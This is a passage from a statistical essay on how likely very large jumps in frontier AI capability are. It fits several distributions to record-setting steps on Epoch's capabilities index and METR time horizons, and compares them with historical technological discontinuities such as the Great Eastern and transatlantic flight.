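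A single line did best on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. On each of the other measures, several accelerating curves also predicted well, so the study is good evidence of acceleration but much weaker evidence for two straight lines in particular.

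Splitting the models into reasoning and non-reasoning also relies partly on hindsight. The ECI test begins with data up to June 2024, three months before the first reasoning models came out. A forecaster at that time could not have fitted a separate trend for reasoning models, so o1 would have appeared as a residual from the single trend.

Even the estimated date of the break depends on the shape of the fitted trend. In its earlier study, Epoch fitted two segments that had to meet at the break, which rules out a sudden shift in level. Of the 5,000 dates it tried, 8 April 2024 gave the best fit, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before and 15.5 after. The 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ended before the first reasoning model existed. A plausible reason is that connected segments can reach the reasoning models' higher level only by turning upwards early. The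 break itself was fairly robust, since the two-segment fit beat a single line in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra parameters.

A forecaster who adds a break after every big jump will always find small residuals and thin tails. This works for predicting the next model in a quiet period. But the odds of a five-year jump depend partly on the odds of another level shift, which the scatter around the second line doesn't measure. The record since GPT-4 covers a little over three years and contains one clear shift, of about 5 points, which is far too little data to fit a distribution to.

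### The ship that was 400 years early, or 11

The *SS Great Eastern*, an iron passenger ship launched in 1858, is the most extreme example of how a curve's shape can change the answer. It was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships because no long record of ships in general was available. If warship sizes grew exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend in tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years ahead in weight. Sixfold growth in 416 years is only about 0.4% a year, so almost any big ship would appear centuries early on an exponential trend.

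Warship sizes had been speeding up, however, and a hyperbola fits them well:

$$\text{tonnage} = \left(\frac{1}{c \cdot \text{year} + d}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With a negative $c$, the denominator shrinks every year and reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula gives an infinite tonnage. The curve therefore predicts a ship of any size by 1869, so a ship launched in 1858, as the *Great Eastern* was, can be at most 11 years early. The *Great Eastern* is 11 years early on this curve. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives 11 or 13 years, depending on the measure of size. The 11 years are the time left until the curve becomes infinite, and would be the same for a ship ten times as large.

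The hyperbola fit the data available in 1858, but it was eventually wrong, since it predicted infinitely large ships in 1869. The choice of measure also matters. The *Great Eastern* was not quite twice as long as its predecessors, and Sempere, in *Discontinuous Progress*, puts the jump in length at about 40 years. That seems the most useful of the three answers, because it took 41 years for another ship to exceed the *Great Eastern*'s length.

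A hyperbola was also among the eight curves that Epoch fitted to AI capabilities. Someone who expects AI progress to follow a hyperbola that diverges in ten years can't consistently assign any probability to a twenty-year jump. They might still expect enormous gains from the next few models, but those gains would be on schedule under that baseline.

A current dispute about Anthropic has the same structure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined the company's internal data and found that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index behind this estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the gain, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating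 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone would also fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model with no other change in the rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

If it was a step, it belongs with the frontier steps and makes the tail heavier, but if it was an acceleration, it belongs in the baseline. If the whole frontier sped up by a factor of 1.9, a normal year would bring 27 points and a five-year jump would require 135. With the noise unchanged, the power-law odds of a five-year jump would fall from 7 to 1.5 in 100,000, because faster progress raises the number of points that count as five years.

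### Doublings instead of points

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It has grown roughly exponentially, so its baseline trend is expressed as a doubling time. METR (2026) published a table with three doubling times in January and has since revised it.

| Models included | Doubling time (days) | Doublings in five years | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
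| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 9 | 630-fold |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 14 | 16,000-fold |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 21 | 1.6 million-fold |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in that table. If it gained five years' growth in a single step, it could do tasks that take a person about 1.7 working years on the slowest baseline, 43 years on the middle one and more than 4,000 years on the fastest. The size of a five-year jump therefore depends heavily on the baseline. The steps in the table are much smaller. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 121 for o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Opus 4.5, and none of those steps is much more than one doubling.

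The fastest and slowest baselines happen to differ by a factor of 2.2, as the two ECI slopes do. If the noise in doublings followed a power law with an exponent of 2.48, switching from the fastest baseline to the slowest would again raise the odds of a five-year jump about sevenfold. If the noise were Gaussian, the switch would again shrink the exponent in the jump's probability by a factor of about five.

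The fitting window matters much more than most details of the analysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons of individual models could change by a factor of 2.3. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell 20%, from 165 days to 131. METR reports that in March it corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a revised doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, which still means 14 doublings in five years.

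The right window depends on whether and when the trend broke. METR's original analysis found a smooth trend from 2019 to 2025, with a doubling about every seven months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* justifies using an exponential because it fitted much better than a line or a hyperbola, but that comparison stopped in March 2025. The two-segment method that dated the ECI's break to April 2024 dates the break in METR's data to October 2024, with a speed-up of only 40%. The later comparison of eight curves links both breaks to reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024. METR's fastest doubling time is fitted to models from January 2024 onward, before any of these dates, so it mixes models from both sides of the break if the later dates are right.

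Part of the disagreement may come from the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Frontier models crossed most of the easy stretch between the release of GPT-4 in 2023 and late 2024. Their progress in that period would look slower if it were measured by difficulty instead of time horizon, and the break in the trend would probably be later and sharper. The difficulty of a jump of nine doublings also depends on where it starts.

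METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure such a jump. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and even a jump from Opus 4.5 equal to one year's growth would exceed that limit on all three baselines.

### Baseline, window and distribution together

The last table gives the ECI odds per frontier step for each combination of slope, window and distribution. Here the window affects only the noise. The rows for the slower slope combine it with recent steps, so they apply if you expect the old trend to return without the smaller steps that went with it.

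| Baseline (points a year) | Window starts at | Size of jump | Gaussian | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.2 | o1-mini | 5 years | $10^{-436}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 14.2 | o1-mini | 10 years | $10^{-1794}$ | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 14.2 | o1-mini | 20 years | $10^{-7281}$ | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
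| 14.2 | GPT-4 | 5 years | $10^{-315}$ | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 14.2 | GPT-4 | 10 years | $10^{-1295}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 14.2 | GPT-4 | 20 years | $10^{-5253}$ | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 6.4 | o1-mini | 5 years | $10^{-83}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
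| 6.4 | o1-mini | 10 years | $10^{-353}$ | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 6.4 | o1-mini | 20 years | $10^{-1456}$ | $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 6.4 | GPT-4 | 5 years | $10^{-61}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 6.4 | GPT-4 | 10 years | $10^{-255}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
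| 6.4 | GPT-4 | 20 years | $10^{-1051}$ | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ |

For a five-year jump, the choice of baseline and window changes the Student-t odds by a factor of 20, the power-law odds by a factor of 26 and the lognormal odds by a factor of 56. The Gaussian odds change by 375 orders of magnitude but are negligible in every case. The lognormal and power-law odds are much closer on the slower baseline, where a five-year jump is 32 points instead of 71, because a lower threshold requires less extrapolation beyond the observed steps. With the window starting at o1-mini, they differ by a factor of 11 at 71 points but by less than two at 32.

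The power law gives the highest odds in the table, 2 in 1,000 per record, for a five-year jump on the slower baseline with the window starting at GPT-4. That window contains 5.2 records a year, so the odds come to about 1% a year.

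## Can the data show which distribution is right?

Even with the baseline and window fixed, the odds of a five-year jump range from $10^{-436}$ to several in 100,000 per frontier step, depending on the distribution. Checking which curve best fits the 12 steps can't settle the choice, because all 12 are below 7 points and a five-year jump is 71 points.

Suppose a forecaster lowers any of the fitted curves by 0.1% everywhere and moves the freed probability to steps larger than 71 points. The odds of a five-year jump are then at least one in 1,000 per step. Each observed step becomes 0.1% less probable, so the 12 steps together become about 1.2% less probable. No test could detect a difference that small, but under the Gaussian the change raises the odds of a five-year jump by more than 430 orders of magnitude.

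### Likelihoods of the 12 steps

The likelihood of a fitted curve is the product of its heights at the observed data points. A higher likelihood means the curve makes the data less surprising. The table shows each curve's likelihood divided by that of the Gaussian.

| Distribution fitted to the 12 steps | Likelihood relative to the Gaussian | Odds of a five-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | $10^{-436}$ |
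| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.8 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Lognormal | 2.8 | $7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Gaussian restricted to positive steps | 4.9 | $10^{-246}$ |

These ratios are small. If a forecaster considered the Gaussian and the lognormal equally plausible beforehand, a ratio of 2.8 would raise the lognormal's probability from 50% to 74%.

The ratio also depends mainly on how well each curve describes ordinary gains of one to three points. The largest step, from o1-mini to o1, favours the lognormal over the Gaussian by a factor of only 2.3. The four steps below 1.2 points favour the lognormal by a factor of 18, and the seven steps between 1.9 and 3.2 points favour the Gaussian by a factor of 15.

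The last row of the table shows how misleading this can be. Much of the lognormal's advantage comes from the Gaussian assigning 8% probability to negative steps, which are impossible. When the Gaussian is restricted to positive values and refitted, it fits 1.7 times as well as the lognormal and gives a five-year jump a probability of $10^{-246}$.

The power law needs a separate comparison, because it describes only the six steps above 2.01 points. A natural rival is an exponential distribution starting at the same threshold, which also has one parameter. The average excess over the threshold is 1.19 points, so the exponential gives a five-year jump odds of

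$$\frac{6}{12}\, e^{-(70.9-2.01)/1.19} \approx 4 \times 10^{-26},$$

compared with $7 \times 10^{-5}$ for the power law. The exponential's likelihood is 1.13 times the power law's. The two curves fit almost equally well and disagree about the odds by a factor of about $10^{21}$.

Clauset and colleagues recommend a test, developed by Vuong, for whether such a ratio means anything. For two curves $f$ and $g$, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

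$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ln f(x_i) - \ln g(x_i)\right].$$

If the terms have a standard deviation of $s$, chance alone typically moves the sum by about $s\sqrt{n}$. For the exponential and the power law, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.12 in the exponential's favour, while $s\sqrt{n}$ is 0.30. The p-value is about 0.7, and Clauset and colleagues trust the sign of $\mathcal{R}$ only if the p-value is small, for example below 0.1. The approximation behind the test is rough for six points, but a better one would hardly make the result clear.

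### Predicting steps that the fit hasn't seen

A curve with enough parameters can fit past data closely and still predict badly. Out-of-sample scoring guards against this by testing each curve on data not used to fit it. A common measure is the log score, the logarithm of the probability density that the curve assigned to the observed outcome. Farmer and Lafond used hindcasts partly because they expected any simple model of technological progress to be wrong in some respects.

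A small version of the exercise uses the 12 steps. It leaves out one step, fits each curve to the other 11, records the density each curve gives the missing step, and repeats this for all 12. The product of these densities is 140 times as high for the lognormal as for the Gaussian, which seems much more decisive than the factor of 2.8.

But o1's step accounts for all of the lognormal's advantage. The other 11 steps have a standard deviation of 0.98 points, which puts o1's gain of 6.03 points 4.3 standard deviations above their mean. The lognormal does 460 times better than the Gaussian on o1's step and about three times worse on the other 11 combined. The factor of 460 depends on treating the standard deviation as known, and it falls to 12 if both fits allow for an unknown variance.

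A forecaster who used an expanding window, as in Epoch AI's comparison of trend lines, would miss the effect entirely. The o1 step came first, so every later fit already includes it and is never tested on predicting it.

The next few records will help in the same limited way. Suppose the step from GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2 really was about 8 points. The lognormal gives a step of that size 57 times the density the Gaussian does, and about twice the density the power law does. The step would be good evidence against the Gaussian. A surprisingly large step would also favour the lognormal over the power law, although the power law gives 11 times higher odds of a five-year jump.

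### How long a direct test would take

The most direct test is to wait and count one-year jumps, meaning steps of at least 14.2 points. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one, it would take an average of 1,000 record-setting releases to see the first, or about 145 years at the recent pace of 6.9 a year. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require about 3,000 releases. The 12 steps so far include no one-year jump, as expected at those odds. But even if the chance were 22% per step, 12 steps would include no such jump one time in 20.

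The fitted curves give a one-year jump these odds:

| Distribution | Odds of a one-year jump, per step | Average wait at 6.9 steps a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1 in 160 | 23 years |
| Power law, exponent 2.48 | 1 in 250 | 37 years |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1 in 2,300 | 330 years |
| Gaussian | 1 in $4 \times 10^{14}$ | $6 \times 10^{13}$ years |

A single one-year jump would be enough to discard the Gaussian, but it would do little to separate the lognormal from the power law. If the lognormal were true, a forecaster who only counted one-year jumps would need about 5,000 releases, which would take more than 700 years, before the evidence typically favoured the lognormal over the power law by 20 to 1. Evidence for a thin tail also accumulates very slowly when no one-year jumps occur, because such jumps are rare even under the heavy-tailed distributions.

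Using the sizes of all the steps takes less data than counting the large ones. If steps above 2.01 points follow the exponential curve, each new one would raise the likelihood ratio of the exponential to the best-fitting power law by about 5% on average, and reaching 20 to 1 would typically take 67 of them. Half of the steps so far are above 2.01 points, so 67 more would take about 134 releases, or 19 years.

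Simulations by Clauset and colleagues suggest a similar sample size. They drew data from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and tested whether a power law could describe each set. The test fits a power law to the data and measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve. It then does the same for artificial power-law data sets, and rejects the power law if at most 10% of them fit worse than the original data.

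With 100 or fewer observations in the tail, the test typically failed to reject the power law for samples from any of the three distributions. Samples of 100 from each distribution also looked roughly straight on a logarithmic plot, which people often take as the sign of a power law. Collecting 100 tail observations on the ECI would take 29 years if half of all steps continue to be above the threshold. Finding the threshold itself takes even more data. In a test designed to be difficult, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 tail observations for good results, which would take 290 years to collect at the same rate.

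They also warn that two distributions that fit the data equally well are not interchangeable for extrapolation. Their examples are major earthquakes and meteor impacts, whose predicted frequency can differ enormously depending on which distribution is used.

### Evidence from other technologies and other measures

If 12 steps can't identify the distribution, a larger body of data might. The best available is Farmer and Lafond's set of 53 technologies, where correlated shocks explained the forecast errors better than heavy tails did. In their correlated model, the change in a technology's log cost is

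$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1},$$

where $v_t$ is this year's shock and $\theta$ is the share of last year's shock that carries over. They needed $\theta = 0.63$ to reproduce the size of the errors. With that value, the variance of progress over long periods is almost twice what independent shocks with the same yearly variance would give.

The forecast errors are only weak evidence against rare jumps. Most of the forecasts used just five yearly changes to estimate the noise, so even Gaussian shocks would produce heavy-tailed errors, which make an occasional large shock hard to notice. The correlated model is also uncertain. Farmer and Lafond's direct estimates of $\theta$ from the individual technologies averaged 0.25, but their test of the pooled errors rejects that value. They leave open whether the model is well specified.

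In METR's data on AI time horizons, the times that different people take on the same task have clear heavy tails. A Student-t distribution fitted to the logarithms of these times describes them better than a lognormal does. These tails affect how precisely anyone can measure a model's time horizon, but they don't show that progress from one model to the next has heavy tails.

Even the shape of the trend in METR's data is hard to determine. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves for ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power of time and an S-curve that levels off. It compares their estimated log scores on data left out of the fit. The scores differ by at most about 6 points, which the post treats as a tie, but the forecasts differ widely. The average forecast date for a 125-year time horizon is July 2032 with the straight line and December 2029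 with the quadratic, while the S-curve almost never reaches that horizon.

The post also tries a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate for that date hardly moves from the range assumed at the start, so the data contain almost no information about it. They also contain almost no information about the far tail of the frontier steps.

Adding more measurements of the same kind may help less than adding independent ones, because results that share tasks and procedures can also share errors. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled a public record of 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 to see whether it could support dated forecasts. Of the record's 71 quantitative results, 52 (73.2%) came from one METR programme, and these provide much less information than 52 independent measurements would. After weighting sources by how many results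 each supplied, Costa calculates that the record is as concentrated as one with 1.85 equally large sources.

Costa also compared seven systems that METR had measured with both an older and a newer version of its task set. On a logarithmic scale, gaps between systems were about 1.2 times as large on the newer version, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A tenfold difference in time horizon on the older version would become roughly a sixteenfold difference on the newer one. If a series switches to the newer version partway through, later steps could therefore look bigger even if progress has not sped up. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a distortion of 10% would take 23 to 31 systems measured on both versions.

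Costa selected the models in the sample rather than using a complete list, so the 73.2% describes this record, not AI evaluation in general. Costa argues that a forecast with a date depends on a particular version of a measurement system, and that forecasters should treat the links between versions as part of the uncertainty. Costa doesn't conclude that forecasting is impossible.

### What the 12 steps measure

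The 12 frontier steps have weaknesses that more sophisticated statistics wouldn't remove. They are all positive because a model that fails to beat the record isn't included. The selection also favours lucky measurements. If two models are equally capable and one scores a point too high, that one is more likely to enter the list, and the next model has to beat an inflated score to set a record.

Small errors in the scores can change which models are on the list. In the edition of the index used here, Epoch AI gives GPT-5 Pro a score of 150.29 (90% interval 148.88 to 152.47), just above GPT-5's 150.00. If GPT-5 Pro had scored slightly below 150, the 0.29-point step would disappear, the next step would grow to 3.06 points, and the odds of a five-year jump under the lognormal distribution would fall by a factor of about 29.

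An error at the other end of the list would have the opposite effect. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 161.59, just below Claude Fable 5's record of 162.48. If it had scored one point higher, which is well within its interval, it would have set a new record and added a step of 0.11 points. The lognormal odds would then rise by a factor of about 27. The estimates produced by these two errors, each too small for anyone to notice, would differ by a factor of nearly 800.

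The gaps between records ranged from 16 to 104 days. At 14.2 points a year, the trend alone brings 0.6 points in the shortest gap and 4.0 in the longest, so the steps shouldn't all come from one distribution. But longer gaps haven't reliably brought bigger steps. The correlation between gap length and step size is 0.28 with o1 included and −0.25 without it. This may be because companies choose release dates for commercial reasons or because measurement error hides the relationship.

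The steps are not independent either, because each score between the first and the last is the end of one step and the start of the next. If o3's score is a point too high, the step to o3 is a point too large and the next one a point too small. If all the variation were measurement error, neighbouring steps would have a correlation of −0.5. The observed correlation is −0.19, but with only 12 steps this estimate is too uncertain to show how much of the variation is error.

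The joint fit behind the index also makes the scores depend on one another, because revising one benchmark's estimated difficulty changes the score of every model tested on it. Some results come from Epoch's own tests and others from outside sources, which don't all run the models in the same way. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Frontier models' scores depend heavily on those benchmarks, so the scores that matter most for the next jump are among the least settled.

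The published intervals show how large these errors might be. For the 12 record-setters other than GPT-5, whose score Epoch fixes, the 90% intervals are 4.7 points wide on average. If the errors are Gaussian, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The scores scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of only 1.16 points, so the stated uncertainty is larger than the scatter, though it should account for only part of it.

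Both numbers can be right if the models share much of their error. An error that stretches the whole scale would widen the intervals without moving individual models off the line. The intervals do tend to widen with distance from GPT-5, reaching 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5. But even if only part of each model's error is specific to that model, that part could account for much of the scatter. A distribution fitted to the 12 steps may then mostly describe the index's measurement error, and there is no reason to expect the tail of that error to resemble the tail of real progress.

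### Averaging over distributions

A forecaster who can't identify the right distribution doesn't have to pick one. If $w_j$ is the probability that distribution $j$ is right, and $P_j$ is the odds of a five-year jump under it, the overall odds are

$$P = \sum_j w_j P_j, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

This extends the formula that Ord and colleagues used for a possibly flawed argument. With 99% weight on the Gaussian and 1% on the power law, the odds of a five-year jump are

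$$0.99 \times 10^{-436} + 0.01 \times 7 \times 10^{-5} \approx 7 \times 10^{-7}$$

per step. The Gaussian contributes nothing visible, whereas changing the power law's weight from 1% to 2% would double the answer.

The table varies the weight and the distribution that gets the remaining weight. The last column uses the version of the power law that averages over possible exponents, which puts the odds of a five-year jump at one in 450.

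| Weight on the power law | Exponent 2.48, rest on the Gaussian | Exponent 2.48, rest on the lognormal | Exponent unknown, rest on the lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $7 \times 10^{-8}$ | $7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $9 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 1% | $7 \times 10^{-7}$ | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 10% | $7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 100% | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-3}$ |

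The distribution with the heaviest tail largely determines the combined odds when the others give far lower odds. If the lognormal, which also has a fairly heavy tail, gets 99% of the weight, putting the other 1% on the power law with exponent 2.48 barely changes the result. But if that 1% goes to the power law with an unknown exponent, it contributes three times as much to the combined odds as the lognormal does.

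One objection is that the starting weights are a judgement, since nothing in the 12 steps supports 1% over 0.1% or 10%. The data can update a weight, but only to the extent that the distributions give the data different likelihoods. If a forecaster starts with 1% on the power law and 99% on the exponential, the six largest steps lower the power law's weight only to 0.9%. The estimated odds of a rare event then depend mostly on an opinion the forecaster held before looking at the data, and the arithmetic may make that opinion seem more scientific than it is.

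Using a single distribution is also a judgement, because it gives one family a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0, usually without mentioning it. A forecaster who reports $10^{-436}$ has claimed to be certain that no heavier tail is possible. Clauset and colleagues similarly note that their tests can rule out particular hypotheses, but the researcher must still decide which hypotheses are reasonable. Stating the weights at least lets other people disagree with them. Forecasters could, for example, base the weights on how often other technologies have made large jumps.

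A more difficult objection is that the list of distributions has no natural end. Somebody can always add one with a heavier tail, give it 1% weight, and raise the odds again. A distribution with that weight can add at most one percentage point to the odds per step, but a 1% chance per step is already about 7% a year, far above anything the fitted curves give. An outside argument, such as a physical limit on a single model's gain or the steadiness of the trend, has to exclude the most extreme candidates.

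The ordinary weighted average follows from the rules of probability if each weight is the chance that the corresponding distribution is right. Averaging the exponents of the probabilities instead would prevent one heavy-tailed curve from dominating, and would give about $10^{-432}$ with 99% on the Gaussian and 1% on the power law. But it lets the lowest probability override all the others, which seems worse when that probability comes from extending a curve to 12 times the largest observation.

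To put the odds of a five-year jump below one in a million per step, a forecaster has to give the power law with exponent 2.48 a weight of less than 1.4%. For the version with an unknown exponent, the weight has to be below one in 2,200. A forecaster might have good reasons for giving the power law so little weight, but the 12 steps are about equally probable under either curve, so those reasons would have to come from knowledge of how AI developers make progress.

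## How large have the jumps been, in AI and in other technologies?

Twelve frontier steps are too few to settle how much weight a heavy tail deserves, but the history of other technologies may help. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports AI Impacts' search for abrupt advances in 37 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ten events each brought more than 100 years of progress at the previous trend, and five more brought between 10 and 100 years. Another 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, and often by a hundred, but the earlier data were too short, sparse or noisy for the departures to be clearly remarkable.

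### Ten jumps of more than a century

The ten largest clear cases are the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German cannon of the First World War), nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987.

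Several of the jumps happened when a technology that was already improving crossed a threshold that let it compete for the record. Aeroplanes got steadily faster after 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had had that range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By 1919, when a plane made the crossing, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Missiles are a more extreme case, because an unpowered projectile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, and the previous record for delivering a military payload was 288 knots.

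The steps before such a jump are a very poor guide to it. In AI Impacts' record of payload speeds, the only departure of ten years or more between Columbus's second voyage in 1493 and the flight of 1919 was a steamship in 1884, which was ten years early. The flight was 351 years early, a departure 35 times as large. There was slightly more warning for superconductors. The largest departure before 1986 was 14 years, a new class of materials then brought one of 26 years, and the jump of 140 years followed a year later. A five-year jump on the ECI would be about 12 times the largest of the 12 steps, and jumps that far beyond the earlier record have sometimes happened. But a forecaster would have done better by watching the right technology than by fitting a curve to past records. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds before 1957, and Grace thinks that somebody who tracked both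 could have predicted the missile's jump.

Jumps also tend to change the trend that follows. About 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the annual rise in the record temperature for superconductors went from 0.41 kelvin to 5.7 kelvin. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a five-year jump in AI progress would probably also make the old baseline useless for forecasting later progress.

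### The tail of the historical jumps

None of the fits to the ECI has a tail as heavy as the one in the historical data. AI Impacts lists 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, counting an event more than once if it affected several measures. Of these, 39 were worth at least a hundred years. If the sizes followed a power law, its tail exponent would be

$$a = \log_{10}\frac{88}{39} \approx 0.35,$$

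compared with 2.48 for the frontier steps. Raising the threshold from 10 to 100 years divides the number of historical jumps by 2.3, whereas it divides the fitted odds for the ECI by about 300. Counting only the clear cases, 20 of at least ten years and 14 of at least a hundred, gives an exponent of 0.15.

Using either exponent for AI would be a mistake, because the list mixes trends that moved at very different speeds, and even a moderate leap equals many years of progress on a slow trend. The 1987 superconductor roughly tripled the record temperature, which equaled 140 years of progress only because the record had been rising so slowly. The exponent for the clear cases is also too low for another reason. A departure from an ambiguous trend has to be larger before a researcher will call it clear, so the clear cases tend to exclude smaller departures.

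### How the cases were found

According to Grace, 32% of trends had at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress. On average, a trend had such a jump in 0.1% of years, and these jumps made up 1.4% of new data points and 14% of total progress.

These rates are probably too high for an arbitrary technology, because the researchers started with inventions that looked as if they might have been discontinuous, such as the cotton gin, and offered a bounty for suggestions. They then chose measures related to those inventions and looked for data. AI Impacts therefore treats its rates as a loose upper bound. Smaller biases push the rates down, because the data for some trends cover only a limited period and may miss jumps outside it. Grace also reports that the team found many discontinuities where it wasn't particularly looking for them, and that she now thinks they are more common than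 she had expected.

The number of discontinuities also varied greatly with the kind of measure. The 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Trends that looked consistently linear or consistently exponential were about half as likely to have a discontinuity as those that switched between the two. The ECI measures overall performance rather than a single feature, which suggests a lower rate than the average. It is less clear whether the ECI counts as consistently linear, since its slope roughly doubled in 2024.

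A list that someone else compiled for another purpose avoids much of the selection problem. One forecaster took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, read briefly about each, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the discontinuities, or 24% of the list, seemed big. If closer study confirmed a third of those, the share would be 8%. A third may be slightly too low. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the same technologies, including seven that the forecaster had marked as plausible big discontinuities, and had found clear jumps of over a century in three of the eight.

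The forecaster also estimated how long a technology takes to make its first big jump. The average wait was 88 years, or about a 1% chance per year, excluding printing and counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. That average includes only technologies that did jump, so the forecaster multiplied the 1% by a roughly 10% chance that a technology ever jumps, which gives 0.1% a year. For AI, the forecaster raised the 1% to 2% and the 10% to 30%, which gives 0.6% a year. The forecaster based that adjustment on general forecasting experience and expected it to change with more thought.

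### Beside the fitted odds

Comparing these rates with the ECI requires fitted odds at the same threshold, a hundred years of the baseline trend. That equals 1,418 points, which has no real meaning on the index but can still be used in the formulas.

| Source of the estimate | What counts as a jump | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| ECI steps, power law with exponent 2.48 | 100 years of trend | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
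| ECI steps, lognormal with unknown variance | 100 years of trend | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| ECI steps, power law with unknown exponent | 100 years of trend | $1 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| AI Impacts, average trend | Clear jump of 100 years | $1 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Wikipedia list, any technology | Large, clear jump (by judgement) | $1 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Wikipedia list, adjusted for AI | Large, clear jump (by judgement) | $6 \times 10^{-3}$ |
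| Wikipedia list, technologies that do jump | Big jump (by judgement) | $1 \times 10^{-2}$ |

The power law with an unknown exponent closely matches the historical rate, but mostly by coincidence. About 88% of its probability comes from exponents below 1, which are hard to reconcile with a stable baseline.

The historical and fitted figures also use different units. A yearly rate of 0.1% and a rate of 1.4% per data point imply that new records in the historical trends came roughly 14 years apart. Records on the ECI come about seven times a year. If each had a 1.4% chance of being a huge jump, the chance would be 9% a year, about 90 times the historical yearly rate. The historical data don't show which rate would carry over to AI. The yearly rate seems more sensible, because companies can set more records by releasing more versions of a model, which shouldn't make breakthroughs more frequent.

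The speed of the trend differs even more. Five points on the ECI corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the baseline of 14.2 points a year equals about 2.8 doublings a year. The last column of the table converts the historical leaps to that pace.

| Event | Improvement over the previous record | Years of its own trend | Years at 2.8 doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | About 3-fold | 140 | 0.6 |
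| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | About 4-fold | 351 | 0.7 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 35-fold | About 500 | 1.8 |
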